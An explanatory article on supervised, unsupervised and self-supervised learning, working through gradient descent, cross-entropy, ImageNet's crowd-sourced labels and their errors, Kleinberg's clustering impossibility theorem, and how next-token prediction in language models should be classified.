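# Supervised and unsupervised learning, and why neither tells engineers what a model computes

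## How a neural network learns from labelled answers

Supervised learning and unsupervised learning are two ways of training a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that an automatic procedure sets from data. In supervised learning, every training example comes with a correct answer, called a label. A photograph might be labelled "dog", or an email "spam". In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the procedure searches for structure in the examples themselves, for instance by grouping similar ones. Most of the training data for today's large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is unlabelled text.

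Engineers can train a working model with either supervised or unsupervised learning without finding out how it works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Supervised learning is the easier place to start looking for the source of this gap, because there is always a labelled answer to compare the model's output with.

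### One weight, one update

Suppose someone wants to predict a taxi fare from the length of the ride. About the simplest model that could work multiplies the distance $x$ by a number $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x$$

Here $w$ is the model's only parameter. A parameter, or weight, is a number inside the model that training adjusts. Training starts with a guess, say $w = 1$. A passenger reports that a ride of 2 kilometres cost 6 euros, so the input is 2 and the label is 6. The model predicts 2.

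Training uses a measure of how bad that is, called the loss. For quantities like fares, a common choice is the squared error, which here is $(2 - 6)^2 = 16$. The remaining steps change $w$ to make this number smaller.

Calculus supplies the direction. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2x(wx - y)$, which comes to $2 \times 2 \times (2 - 6) = -16$. A negative slope means that a larger $w$ gives a smaller loss. Gradient descent takes a step against the slope, and the engineer scales the step with a factor called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

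$$w_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 1.8$$

The prediction is now 3.6 euros and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. A second step moves $w$ to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3, each removing 40% of the remaining error. If the learning rate is too high, a step can increase the loss. At 0.3, the first step would have moved $w$ to 5.8 and raised the loss from 16 to 31.36.

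If we add a second ride of 5 kilometres for 14 euros, no single $w$ fits both rides. Gradient descent on the average of the two losses settles at about 2.83, which gets each fare slightly wrong. Training on real data typically ends in a similar compromise between examples.

The engineer chose the form of the model, the loss, the starting value and the learning rate, but training on the data produced the value 2.83. That value is easy to interpret, as euros per kilometre, only because the engineer gave $w$ a meaning before training began. Parameters quickly stop being this easy to interpret as a model gains more of them.

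### From one weight to a network

A neural network chains together many small, similar calculations, each performed by a neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a separate weight, adds the results and one more parameter (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A popular function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation.

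Suppose a neuron has weights 4 and −0.5 and a bias of −0.5. For the inputs 0.5 and 2, the sum is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. If the first input falls to 0.1, the sum is −1.1 and the activation is 0. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the next layer takes their activations as its inputs. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer produces one number for each class. Without the bend in the ReLU, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

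Training such a network follows the taxi rule, except that every parameter now has its own slope. The full list of slopes is the gradient. An algorithm called backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the loss, layer by layer, with the chain rule of calculus, and it delivers all the slopes together at a small multiple of the cost of one prediction. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the update is

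$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

In practice, engineers compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples, update the network's weights, and repeat with new batches for a very long time.

Each slope measures only how the loss would change if one parameter increased slightly while all the others stayed fixed. It gives no information about what role the parameter plays, or whether it has a role that a person could name.

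### Scoring a classifier

Squared error suits fares. For categories the standard loss is cross-entropy, and it works on probabilities. Suppose a network has to sort photographs into dogs, cats and foxes, and for one photograph its last layer gives the scores 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05. A function called softmax raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The label is "dog". The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

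$$\ell = -\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$$

The loss would have been 0.01 if the model had assigned "dog" a probability of 0.99, 1.10 if it had split the probability evenly among the three classes, and about 2.30 if it had assigned "dog" a probability of 0.1. As the probability of the correct class approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so confident mistakes produce a very large loss.

The slope of this loss with respect to each score is the probability minus 1 for the correct class and the probability itself for the others. Here the slopes are −0.3 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox. Gradient descent therefore pushes the dog score up and the other two down, the cat score twice as hard as the fox score. The label only determines which of the three scores goes up.

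The loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the correct label. It would still be 0.36 if all of the remaining probability were on "cat". More importantly, the loss doesn't depend on how the network reached 0.7. A network that used the shape of the ears would get the same loss as one that used the lawn under the dog.

### The supervised objective

Put the pieces together and supervised learning has a one-line definition. In the form that Rudzicz (2026), in *M02*, a lecture from a university course on machine learning, gives it, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the following average small:

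$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

There are $n$ training pairs, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. The model with parameters $\theta$ turns $x_i$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$, the loss $\ell$ compares the prediction with the label, and the sum takes the average. Rudzicz's toy case has four examples and the crudest possible loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model gets one of the four wrong, so the average is 0.25. (That loss is fine for reporting results but useless for gradient descent, since a tiny change in a parameter almost never flips an answer and the slope is nearly always zero. Cross-entropy responds to every small change in probability.)

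A low average on the training pairs is only a means. What people want is a low loss on new inputs, which Rudzicz writes as the expected loss over the whole distribution from which the examples come:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim p}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),\, Y)\big]$$

A model generalises if its loss stays low on examples that come from the same distribution as the training data but were not used in training. Engineers cannot compute the expected loss over that distribution exactly, because they do not have all the future examples, so they hold back a test set and measure the loss on it. They need a separate test set because a large network can drive its training loss close to zero even when the labels are random. Generalisation in this sense covers only examples from the same distribution, so a fare model that generalises perfectly to other daytime rides in the same city may be badly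 wrong on rides charged at the night tariff.

### ImageNet: where the labels came from

The formula takes the labels $y_i$ as given, but in practice somebody has to produce them. The best-documented case is ImageNet, a database of photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, practitioners who say "ImageNet" usually mean a smaller collection, the one for the 2012 edition of an annual image-recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this collection, which has 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. Each image has one label, and there are 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for checking models (the validation set) and 100,000 for the final test.

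The labels began as search queries. For each class, the team searched the web for its WordNet synonyms, also in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and downloaded the results. Most were wrong. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, reported in her 2010 slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, that in the mammal branch an average of only 26% of the candidates for a category showed the right animal. People therefore had to check the images. Li calculated that with 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates per category, three people checking each image and a rate of two images per second, the work would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years.

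In the summer of 2008 the team found Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. By December the dataset had 3 million images, and by April 2010 it had 11 million. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries eventually took part, according to *Datasets*.

The workers read the definition of one category and picked out the images that fitted it from a set of candidates, rather than naming what they saw. Several people voted on each image, and the number depended on the category. Russakovsky and colleagues mention that a cat needed far fewer voters than a Burmese cat, which might need five. To decide how many votes each category required, they first collected at least ten votes on each image in a random sample from every category.

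Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) give a reasonable estimate of the price in *Neglected Free Lunch*. They repeated the crowd-work for the 1.28 million training images with one worker per image, which cost 24,000 US dollars, or a little under two cents per image. They estimated that ten workers per image would cost 240,000 dollars.

The labels provide little information for their cost. Each one picks one class out of 1,000, so it carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits, and less if some classes are more common than others. Across all the training images, the workers' judgement therefore contributes at most about 12.8 million bits to the loss, or 1.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph.

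The original project kept only which images the workers selected. Han and colleagues also recorded where people clicked to select an image, and in 82.9% of the cases they could check, the click landed on the object. Classifiers they trained to predict the click position along with the class generalised better and relied less on the background. So a classifier's reliance on the lawn under the dog is a practical problem, and a class label alone does little to prevent it.

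### When labels are wrong, or missing

Russakovsky and colleagues checked the labels of 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%. Later checks found a much higher error rate. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images as possibly mislabelled, then showed each flagged image to five workers. For 2,916 images, nearly 6% of the whole set, fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the given label. In about half of these cases, a majority chose the same alternative class. In the rest, the workers saw both classes or neither, or could not agree. The figure is a lower bound because nobody reviewed the images the algorithm did not flag.

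Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, went further and had seven trained annotators relabel the full validation set from scratch. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong. These errors consist of 4,150 images whose original label is not among the correct ones and another 1,886 that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images contain objects of more than one class, so a single label cannot describe them fully.

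Part of the large jump from 0.3% to 12% probably comes from the question the workers were asked. A worker who sees a snake under the heading "Saharan horned viper" will tend to say yes if it looks like the reference pictures. One such snake in the validation set was a sidewinder, a different species that looks almost the same to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also redrew some class definitions, so not all of the 12% are mistakes by the original workers. Their count is still the more careful one, but it covers only the validation images. Han and colleagues provide a hint about the training images. Their workers selected just 86.7% of the original pictures when they saw them again among other candidates.

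A label is an answer that someone or something outside the data has attached to an example, and it is "correct" only in the sense that training treats it as correct. The objective contains $y_i$ and no separate term for the truth, so an example wrongly labelled "viper" would push the parameters towards "viper" exactly as hard as a real viper does.

Northcutt and colleagues tested networks on the validation images with wrong labels. Larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The networks had not trained on these images, so they cannot have memorised the answers. The labelling mistakes follow patterns that presumably also run through the training set, and the larger networks had learned these patterns and applied them to new images. The results of Volkov and colleagues fit this reading. Corrected labels raised the measured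 accuracy of conventionally supervised classifiers by at most 1.2 percentage points, against 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which depend less on ImageNet's labels and so were less likely to have learned its labelling patterns.

Labels can also be missing. A hospital may have a million scans but diagnoses for only a thousand. Semi-supervised learning uses both the labelled and unlabelled scans, but it needs an assumption to connect them, for example that scans in the same natural cluster tend to share a diagnosis. One old method, self-training, fits a model to the labelled scans, uses it to predict diagnoses for the rest, and then trains again with the most confident predictions treated as labels. These predictions are targets, the broader term for whatever training scores the output against, but they aren't strictly labels because they come from the model rather than an outside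 source. The distinction matters in practice. Rudzicz warns that self-training can amplify its own mistakes if the unlabelled scans come from a different kind of patient.

Rudzicz also gives the example of a company that has 100,000 customer records and knows the later revenue for 500 of them. An analyst groups all the records by similarity without using the revenue figures and calls the result semi-supervised. It is actually unsupervised, because the labels never enter the objective. The same test will be useful for next-word prediction, where the targets are already in the text and nobody added them as labels.

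### Tokens and transformers

Language models work on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a running vector for every token in the input, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed transformers in these terms in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and researchers now call the running vector the residual stream.

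A standard layer adds to each token's vector twice. First, attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from their vectors. Next, a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately and adds its result. *Tracr* (2023) gives the MLP's formula as $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the activations of the MLP's neurons, which are the same kind as the neuron worked through above. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. As in the example with dogs, cats and foxes, softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy measures the error against the correct answer.

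### What engineers write, and what they don't

For any of these networks, engineers write the architecture (the number and size of the layers and how they connect), the objective, and the update rule, with its learning rate and random starting values. They also choose and clean the data. Together these make up the training recipe, and its code is ordinary software that a competent programmer can read.

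The update rule, not the engineers, sets the parameter values. It does so over a very large number of small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little on some batch of examples. The trained network is the architecture together with those values, which make a classifier of dog breeds behave differently from an untrained network with the same layers. Anyone who has the file can print every parameter and repeat every multiplication. This printout is enough to explain the taxi model, because its only number is a price per kilometre, but an image classifier's printout contains millions of numbers to which no engineer assigned a meaning.

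A transformer's weights can also be compiled from a program instead of learned. The compiler *Tracr* takes a short program that a person has written in a readable language and turns it into transformer weights that carry it out. The purpose of these weights is known because the program came first, whereas gradient descent produces weights for which no one has written a program.

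## Learning from unlabelled data, and where next-word prediction belongs

Supervised learning needs a label for every example, while unsupervised learning uses the examples alone. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville illustrate the difference in *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, with a dataset of 150 iris plants. The dataset gives each plant's species and four measurements (the length and width of the sepals and of the petals). A supervised algorithm can use the species as labels $y$ and learn to predict them from the measurements $x$, usually by estimating $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each species given the measurements. An unsupervised algorithm gets only the measurements and uses them to estimate the distribution they come from, $p(x)$, or to learn some useful property of that distribution.

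Unsupervised learning covers tasks that look quite different. The classic ones are sorting examples into groups (clustering), compressing them to fewer numbers, and estimating how probable each one is. Next-word prediction is a case of estimating probabilities, but clustering shows most clearly what else is lost when there are no labels.

### Two ways to split a square

Clustering divides examples into groups whose members resemble each other. In k-means, a common method, the engineer chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places one centre per group to make the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres small. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

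Suppose the data are the four corners of a square, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the engineer asks for two groups. Splitting the corners into left and right puts the centres at (0, 1) and (2, 1). Each corner is at distance 1 from its centre, so the total squared distance is 4. Splitting them into top and bottom also gives 4. Separating one corner from the other three gives 5.33, and pairing diagonally opposite corners gives 8. There are therefore two best answers, and which one the algorithm returns depends on where its centres started. Collecting more points at the same four corners in equal numbers would not break the tie.

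A few labels would break the tie. If the points were patients, and a doctor had diagnosed the two on the left with one disease and the two on the right with another, the left-right split would be correct. Without labels, the engineer may break the tie by accident. If a change of units halves the vertical numbers, the square becomes a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. The left-right split then has a total of 1 and the top-bottom split still has 4, although nothing about the patients has changed.

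One tie on one tiny dataset might be bad luck. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved something much more general. He considered any method that takes the distances between a set of points and returns a division into groups, and he asked for three properties:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all the distances by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the distances are in miles or kilometres.
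- **Richness.** Every possible division of the points is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** If points in the same group move closer together, or stay as they are, while points in different groups move further apart, or stay as they are, the groups remain the same.

No method has all three properties. If one did, then by richness it would put every point in a group of its own for some set of distances $d$. Since no two points share a group, consistency lets us lengthen any of these distances without changing the answer. We can multiply any other set of distances $e$ by a number large enough that each exceeds its counterpart in $d$, so the method must again put every point on its own. By scale invariance, it must do the same for the original $e$. Since $e$ could be any set of distances, the method always puts every point on its own, which contradicts richness.

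Practical methods therefore lack at least one of these properties. A method that always returns two groups lacks richness. One that joins any points less than a metre apart lacks scale invariance, because doubling every distance can change its answer. Some people would rather give up consistency, with good reason. If half of a group contracts into one tight clump and the other half into another, most observers would see two groups, but consistency still requires one. Researchers have since found weaker requirements that ordinary methods can meet, and k-means meets them when the data contain clear groups.

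Clustering can still be useful despite Kleinberg's theorem, which concerns how to define success. A classifier's prediction is counted as correct if it matches the label, even if the label is wrong. To judge a clustering, someone first has to decide what makes a grouping good, and Kleinberg showed that some reasonable-sounding requirements are incompatible.

### Compression and probability

Compressing data to fewer dimensions means replacing each long list of numbers with a shorter one that preserves as much as possible. One way to measure what survives is to rebuild the original from the short version and check the error. The textbook chapter *Beyond supervised learning* gives a general form for unsupervised losses of this kind:

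$$L(f) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, x_i\big)$$

This is the supervised objective with the input $x_i$ in place of the label $y_i$. On its own, it lets $f$ reach zero loss by returning its input unchanged, without learning anything. The engineer has to rule this out, for instance by making $f$ compress each input into fewer numbers before reconstructing it.

Suppose we can store only one number for each corner of the square. If we keep the horizontal coordinate and replace the vertical one with its average, each rebuilt point is off by 1 and the total squared error is 4. Keeping the vertical coordinate or the position along a diagonal also gives 4, so the data again don't determine which number to store. K-means fits the same formula, with $f(x)$ as the nearest centre and $\ell$ as the squared distance.

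Density estimation, or estimating a probability distribution, is easier to evaluate. Suppose a weather log covers ten days, seven dry and three wet, and a model has to give a probability for "dry". Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each day's actual weather. A model that gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, one that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, and one that gives 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. With enough data, the true probabilities have a lower loss than any others, and engineers can compute the loss on days they held back from training. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note that accuracy would be the wrong measure here, since the aim is to get the probabilities right, not to name the more likely outcome.

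Language models therefore escape the particular difficulty that Kleinberg found. Their training has a clear measure of success even though nobody has labelled the text. (That measure applies to the output probabilities. Whether it also settles what happens inside the network is a separate matter.)

### From whole texts to the next token

A language model estimates a probability distribution over texts. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, describes the task this way. There are far too many possible texts to list each one with its probability. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ different sequences of only ten tokens.

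The chain rule of probability breaks the problem into manageable pieces. For two tokens, it is the definition of conditional probability, rearranged:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

For a third token, treat the first two as a block and apply the rule again, which multiplies the right-hand side by $p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$. After $n$ tokens the result is

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

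This is an identity, so it assumes nothing about language and would work just as well from right to left. It replaces one table that would be impossible to build with a series of predictions that a network can compute. Each prediction gives the probability of every one of the 50,257 candidates for the next token, given the tokens so far. A transformer with a softmax at the end produces these probabilities.

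Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each term on the right is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that had to pick the next token. Here is the calculation for a short sentence, with invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
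| The | dog | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The dog | barked | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The dog barked | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.0005 for the whole sentence. The losses add up to 7.60, which is also $-\ln 0.0005$, and average 1.90 per token. Researchers often report $e$ raised to this average, called the perplexity, which here is about 6.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.82 per token and a perplexity of 50,257. In one of Radford and colleagues' tests, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which a person could do only with at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on this test from 99.8 to 8.6.

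During training, the model always receives the real earlier tokens, even where it gave them a low probability. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses the standard name for this, teacher forcing, where the text itself is the "teacher". The four-token sentence therefore gives four input-target pairs with no extra work.

Suppose that in the third row of the table, the model gave "ran" a probability of 0.30, three times as much as "barked". The slope of the loss with respect to the score for "barked" is $0.10 - 1 = -0.90$, and for "ran" it is 0.30. Gradient descent therefore raises the score for "barked" and lowers the score for "ran", although "The dog ran" is good English. Other texts in the collection continue with "ran", and training on them raises the score for "ran" and lowers the score for "barked". If 10% of the texts that begin with these words continue with "barked" and 30% with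 "ran", the average loss is lowest when the model gives the two words those probabilities, just as it was lowest at 0.7 for the dry days.

The next token is therefore a target, but not a correct answer in the way that "dog" is correct for a photograph of a dog. Often no single correct answer exists. In his course slides *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning* (2017), the computer scientist David McAllester observes that such distributions are so broad that almost any single guess will be wrong.

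Raw text instead offers quantity. GPT-2's training set, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, all of it usable as targets. The judgements of ImageNet's workers came to at most 1.6 megabytes. By this crude count, WebText supplied 25,000 times as much, without adjusting for how repetitive English is and how much of it is easy to predict.

### The case for each name

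People who call next-token prediction unsupervised argue that supervised learning requires a teacher outside the data, and that web text comes with no such teacher. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* illustrates the teacher's role with a radiology student who looks at a mammogram, decides whether it shows a tumour, and then hears the correct answer. Web pages, by contrast, were written for readers, and no annotator marked the right continuation of every phrase. OpenAI used the word in this sense when it introduced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) as "a large-scale unsupervised language model".

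On the opposite view, next-token prediction is supervised because of the form of the problem. Supervised learning here means fitting a function from inputs to targets by scoring each prediction against its target. Next-token prediction has inputs (the text so far), targets (the next tokens) and the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier. McAllester calls the next word "mathematically a labeling problem". *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) treats the task as classification with one class per token, and *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026), a theoretical paper, introduces its setting as "supervised learning".

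Both sides of this dispute have the facts right. Nobody annotates web text, and every training step has a target and a classification loss. They disagree only about how to define "supervised", so the question is which definition is more useful.

If supervised learning is defined by its form, hardly anything remains unsupervised. The chain rule works for any list of numbers, so modelling the four iris measurements can be split into a series of prediction problems, such as predicting a sepal's width from its length. Compression and k-means also fit the definition, because both score their output against the input. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville use the chain rule in *Machine Learning Basics* to show that an "ostensibly unsupervised" problem with $n$ variables splits into $n$ supervised ones.

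They also show the reverse. An algorithm can treat the inputs and labels together as one set of data, estimate their joint distribution, and recover the classifier by division:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x, y')}$$

Suppose 8% of emails are spam containing the word "prize", and 2% are legitimate emails containing it. An email with "prize" in it is then spam with probability $0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8$. An unsupervised technique, estimating how often each combination occurs, has solved the supervised problem of predicting whether an email is spam. The textbook therefore calls supervised and unsupervised learning "not formally defined terms", though it keeps the names as a rough guide.

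However, rewriting a problem in either direction doesn't change where the answers came from. The spam labels still came from people who sorted emails, and the next token still came from the page. This is a good reason to define supervised learning by the source of the targets, as we did when we defined a label as an answer from outside the data. The drawback is that next-word prediction then counts as "unsupervised", which wrongly suggests that it has no targets, even though it scores the model on every token.

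### How "self-supervised" caught on

The third name, self-supervised learning, deals with this drawback. It means learning from unlabelled data by predicting one part of the data from another. It is called "supervised" because there is a target, and "self-supervised" because the target comes from the data. Next-token prediction fits this definition. It also uses no labels, so the older name, unsupervised learning, is still correct in the broad sense.

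In 2018 the vocabulary was still unsettled enough that a paper could call a task unsupervised and its examples labeled on the same page. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes training Google's language model of that name on "two unsupervised tasks". In the first, the software picked 15% of the tokens at random, and the model had to predict them from the words on both sides. The software replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. It didn't mask them all because the mask symbol would never appear when people later used the model. In the second task, the model received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first. Half of the pairs were consecutive passages, "labeled as IsNext", and the rest combined a passage with a random one from the collection.

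Both tasks have targets and classification losses, and software made all the targets from the text without an annotator. BERT's training was therefore self-supervised in the sense above. It doesn't follow the chain rule, though, because the model could use words on both sides of the gap.

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, did the most to popularise the new name, "self-supervised learning". At a conference in 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning was the bulk, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, was the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports that he showed the cake again in February 2019 with "unsupervised" replaced by "self-supervised". In slides for a lecture that October, LeCun (2019) wrote that the next revolution in AI "will not be supervised" and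 suggested that self-supervised learning might be the solution. TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020) quotes him explaining that he changed the term because the algorithms are "really akin to supervised learning", since they learn to fill in blanks.

A year later, in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), he and his colleague Ishan Misra went further and called "unsupervised" an "ill-defined and misleading term", because self-supervised learning gets far more feedback than ordinary supervised learning does. The comparison of WebText with ImageNet supports their claim about feedback. Whether "unsupervised" is misleading depends on whether the listener takes "supervision" to mean feedback or a supervisor.

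LeCun popularised the term "self-supervised" but did not invent it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, was using it by 1990. His history of the period, *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990-1991* (2020), lists a method from 1991 under both names in its contents, as "Unsupervised/Self-Supervised Pre-Training".

Self-supervised learning also applies to data other than text. Engineers can remove the colour from photographs and train a network to restore it, or hide the later frames of a video and train it to predict them. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why text is more convenient. The vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next word a probability, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame.

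The change of name was never complete. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes unsupervised, supervised and self-supervised pre-training and puts today's language models in the last group. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), published the same month, still describes next-word prediction under "unsupervised pre-training". *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) objects to the whole vocabulary, saying that such terms "seem brand names" and lack a theoretical basis. That is fair as a remark about the mathematics, but "self-supervised" does convey that nobody had to produce the targets by hand.

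### Hard cases

Some common kinds of training data make it difficult to say whether the targets are labels, even if we judge by the source of the targets.

**Images with captions.** An engineer trains a model to predict the captions of photographs on web pages from the photographs themselves. If the dataset is a collection of photographs, each caption is something a person added, so it looks like a label. If the dataset is a collection of web pages, the photograph and caption are both parts of a page, and predicting one from the other is self-supervised. LeCun and Misra count learning across different media, such as video with its sound, as self-supervised. McAllester sorts data by how much of it there is, and lists captioned images between raw images and images annotated by hand.

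The most useful test is whether someone wrote the caption as an answer for the training task. By this test, captions that a company pays workers to write are labels, while those that a crawler finds are not. Crawled captions also may not describe the image. Someone may have written "Finally some sun!" under a photograph of a dog, for example. ImageNet's team had a similar problem with its image searches, because most of the raw results were wrong. The same photograph and sentence could appear in both kinds of dataset, so you can't always tell which kind you have from the files.

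Unlabelled text can include correct answers supplied by people. On a forum, for example, someone asks for the capital of Australia and someone else replies "Canberra". Radford and colleagues regard such passages as an important part of how GPT-2 learned. One of their examples from WebText quotes a man named Burr, who says he hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better, so the passage happens to include a translation. They tested GPT-2 on a set of questions about documents without training it on any of the set's more than 127,000 examples. It scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with reference answers, and matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had used those examples.

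In pre-training, the forum page is still unlabelled, because the procedure treats "Canberra" like any other token and also scores the model on the question, the user names and the punctuation. If an engineer extracts the exchange and scores the model only on the reply, the training becomes supervised. Radford and colleagues point out that this supervised objective is the unsupervised one "only evaluated on a subset of the sequence". They infer that a model that did as well as possible on the whole sequence would also do as well as possible on the reply. The inference is mathematically correct, but in their preliminary experiments models learned the tasks much more slowly from the unsupervised objective than with explicit supervision.

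It seems reasonable to call training on the extracted reply supervised. The word "Canberra" came from the page, but the engineer chose it as the answer to learn, so it can count as a label that the engineer picked out instead of commissioning. This is a borderline case, though, and nothing important depends on how we classify it.

WebText also reflects another kind of human judgement. To avoid the unintelligible pages that fill most web crawls, the team took only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. People's votes therefore helped choose the unlabelled documents the model trained on. The votes don't make the training supervised, because they never served as targets.

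If a crawler picks up an article that a chatbot wrote, the procedure treats it like any other article, and the training remains self-supervised. But if an engineer sends 10,000 questions to an existing model and trains a new one to reproduce the replies, those replies are labels, because they come from a source outside the questions and the engineer treats them as correct. A model can supply labels under our definition, which requires only that "someone or something" outside the data provide them.

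This differs from the self-training described earlier, where a model's own predictions become its next targets. *Foundations of Large Language Models* notes that self-training needs an initial model to assign the substitute labels, while self-supervised pre-training can start with random weights and raw text.

In **distillation**, engineers train one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. Schmidhuber traces the idea to 1991. When the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote, this is the same as the previous case. But the student can also learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for class $k$ then becomes $p_k - q_k$, where $p_k$ is the student's probability and $q_k$ the teacher's.

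The classifier earlier gave the photograph probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox, and with the label "dog" the slopes were −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a teacher model gives the same photograph 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, the slopes become −0.1, 0.15 and −0.05. Training now lowers only the cat score, and it raises the fox score slightly because the teacher's probability for fox is higher than that of the classifier, the student. Distillation is still supervised learning, because the target comes from outside the photograph, though a model supplies it rather than an annotator.

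The teacher may itself have been trained on labelled or unlabelled data. If it was trained on ImageNet's labels, the student learns indirectly from human judgements. If it is a language model that has only been pre-trained, its targets came from raw text, so the student's labels ultimately derive from unlabelled data. The distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning concerns only the immediate source of the student's targets, so it doesn't show how the teacher was trained.

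### One update rule for every source

The source of the targets determines what they cost, how many there are, and what kinds of mistakes they contain. ImageNet's labels include mistakes made by workers who had to recognise species such as the Saharan horned viper. Targets taken from web text can include false claims that the writers believed or made up.

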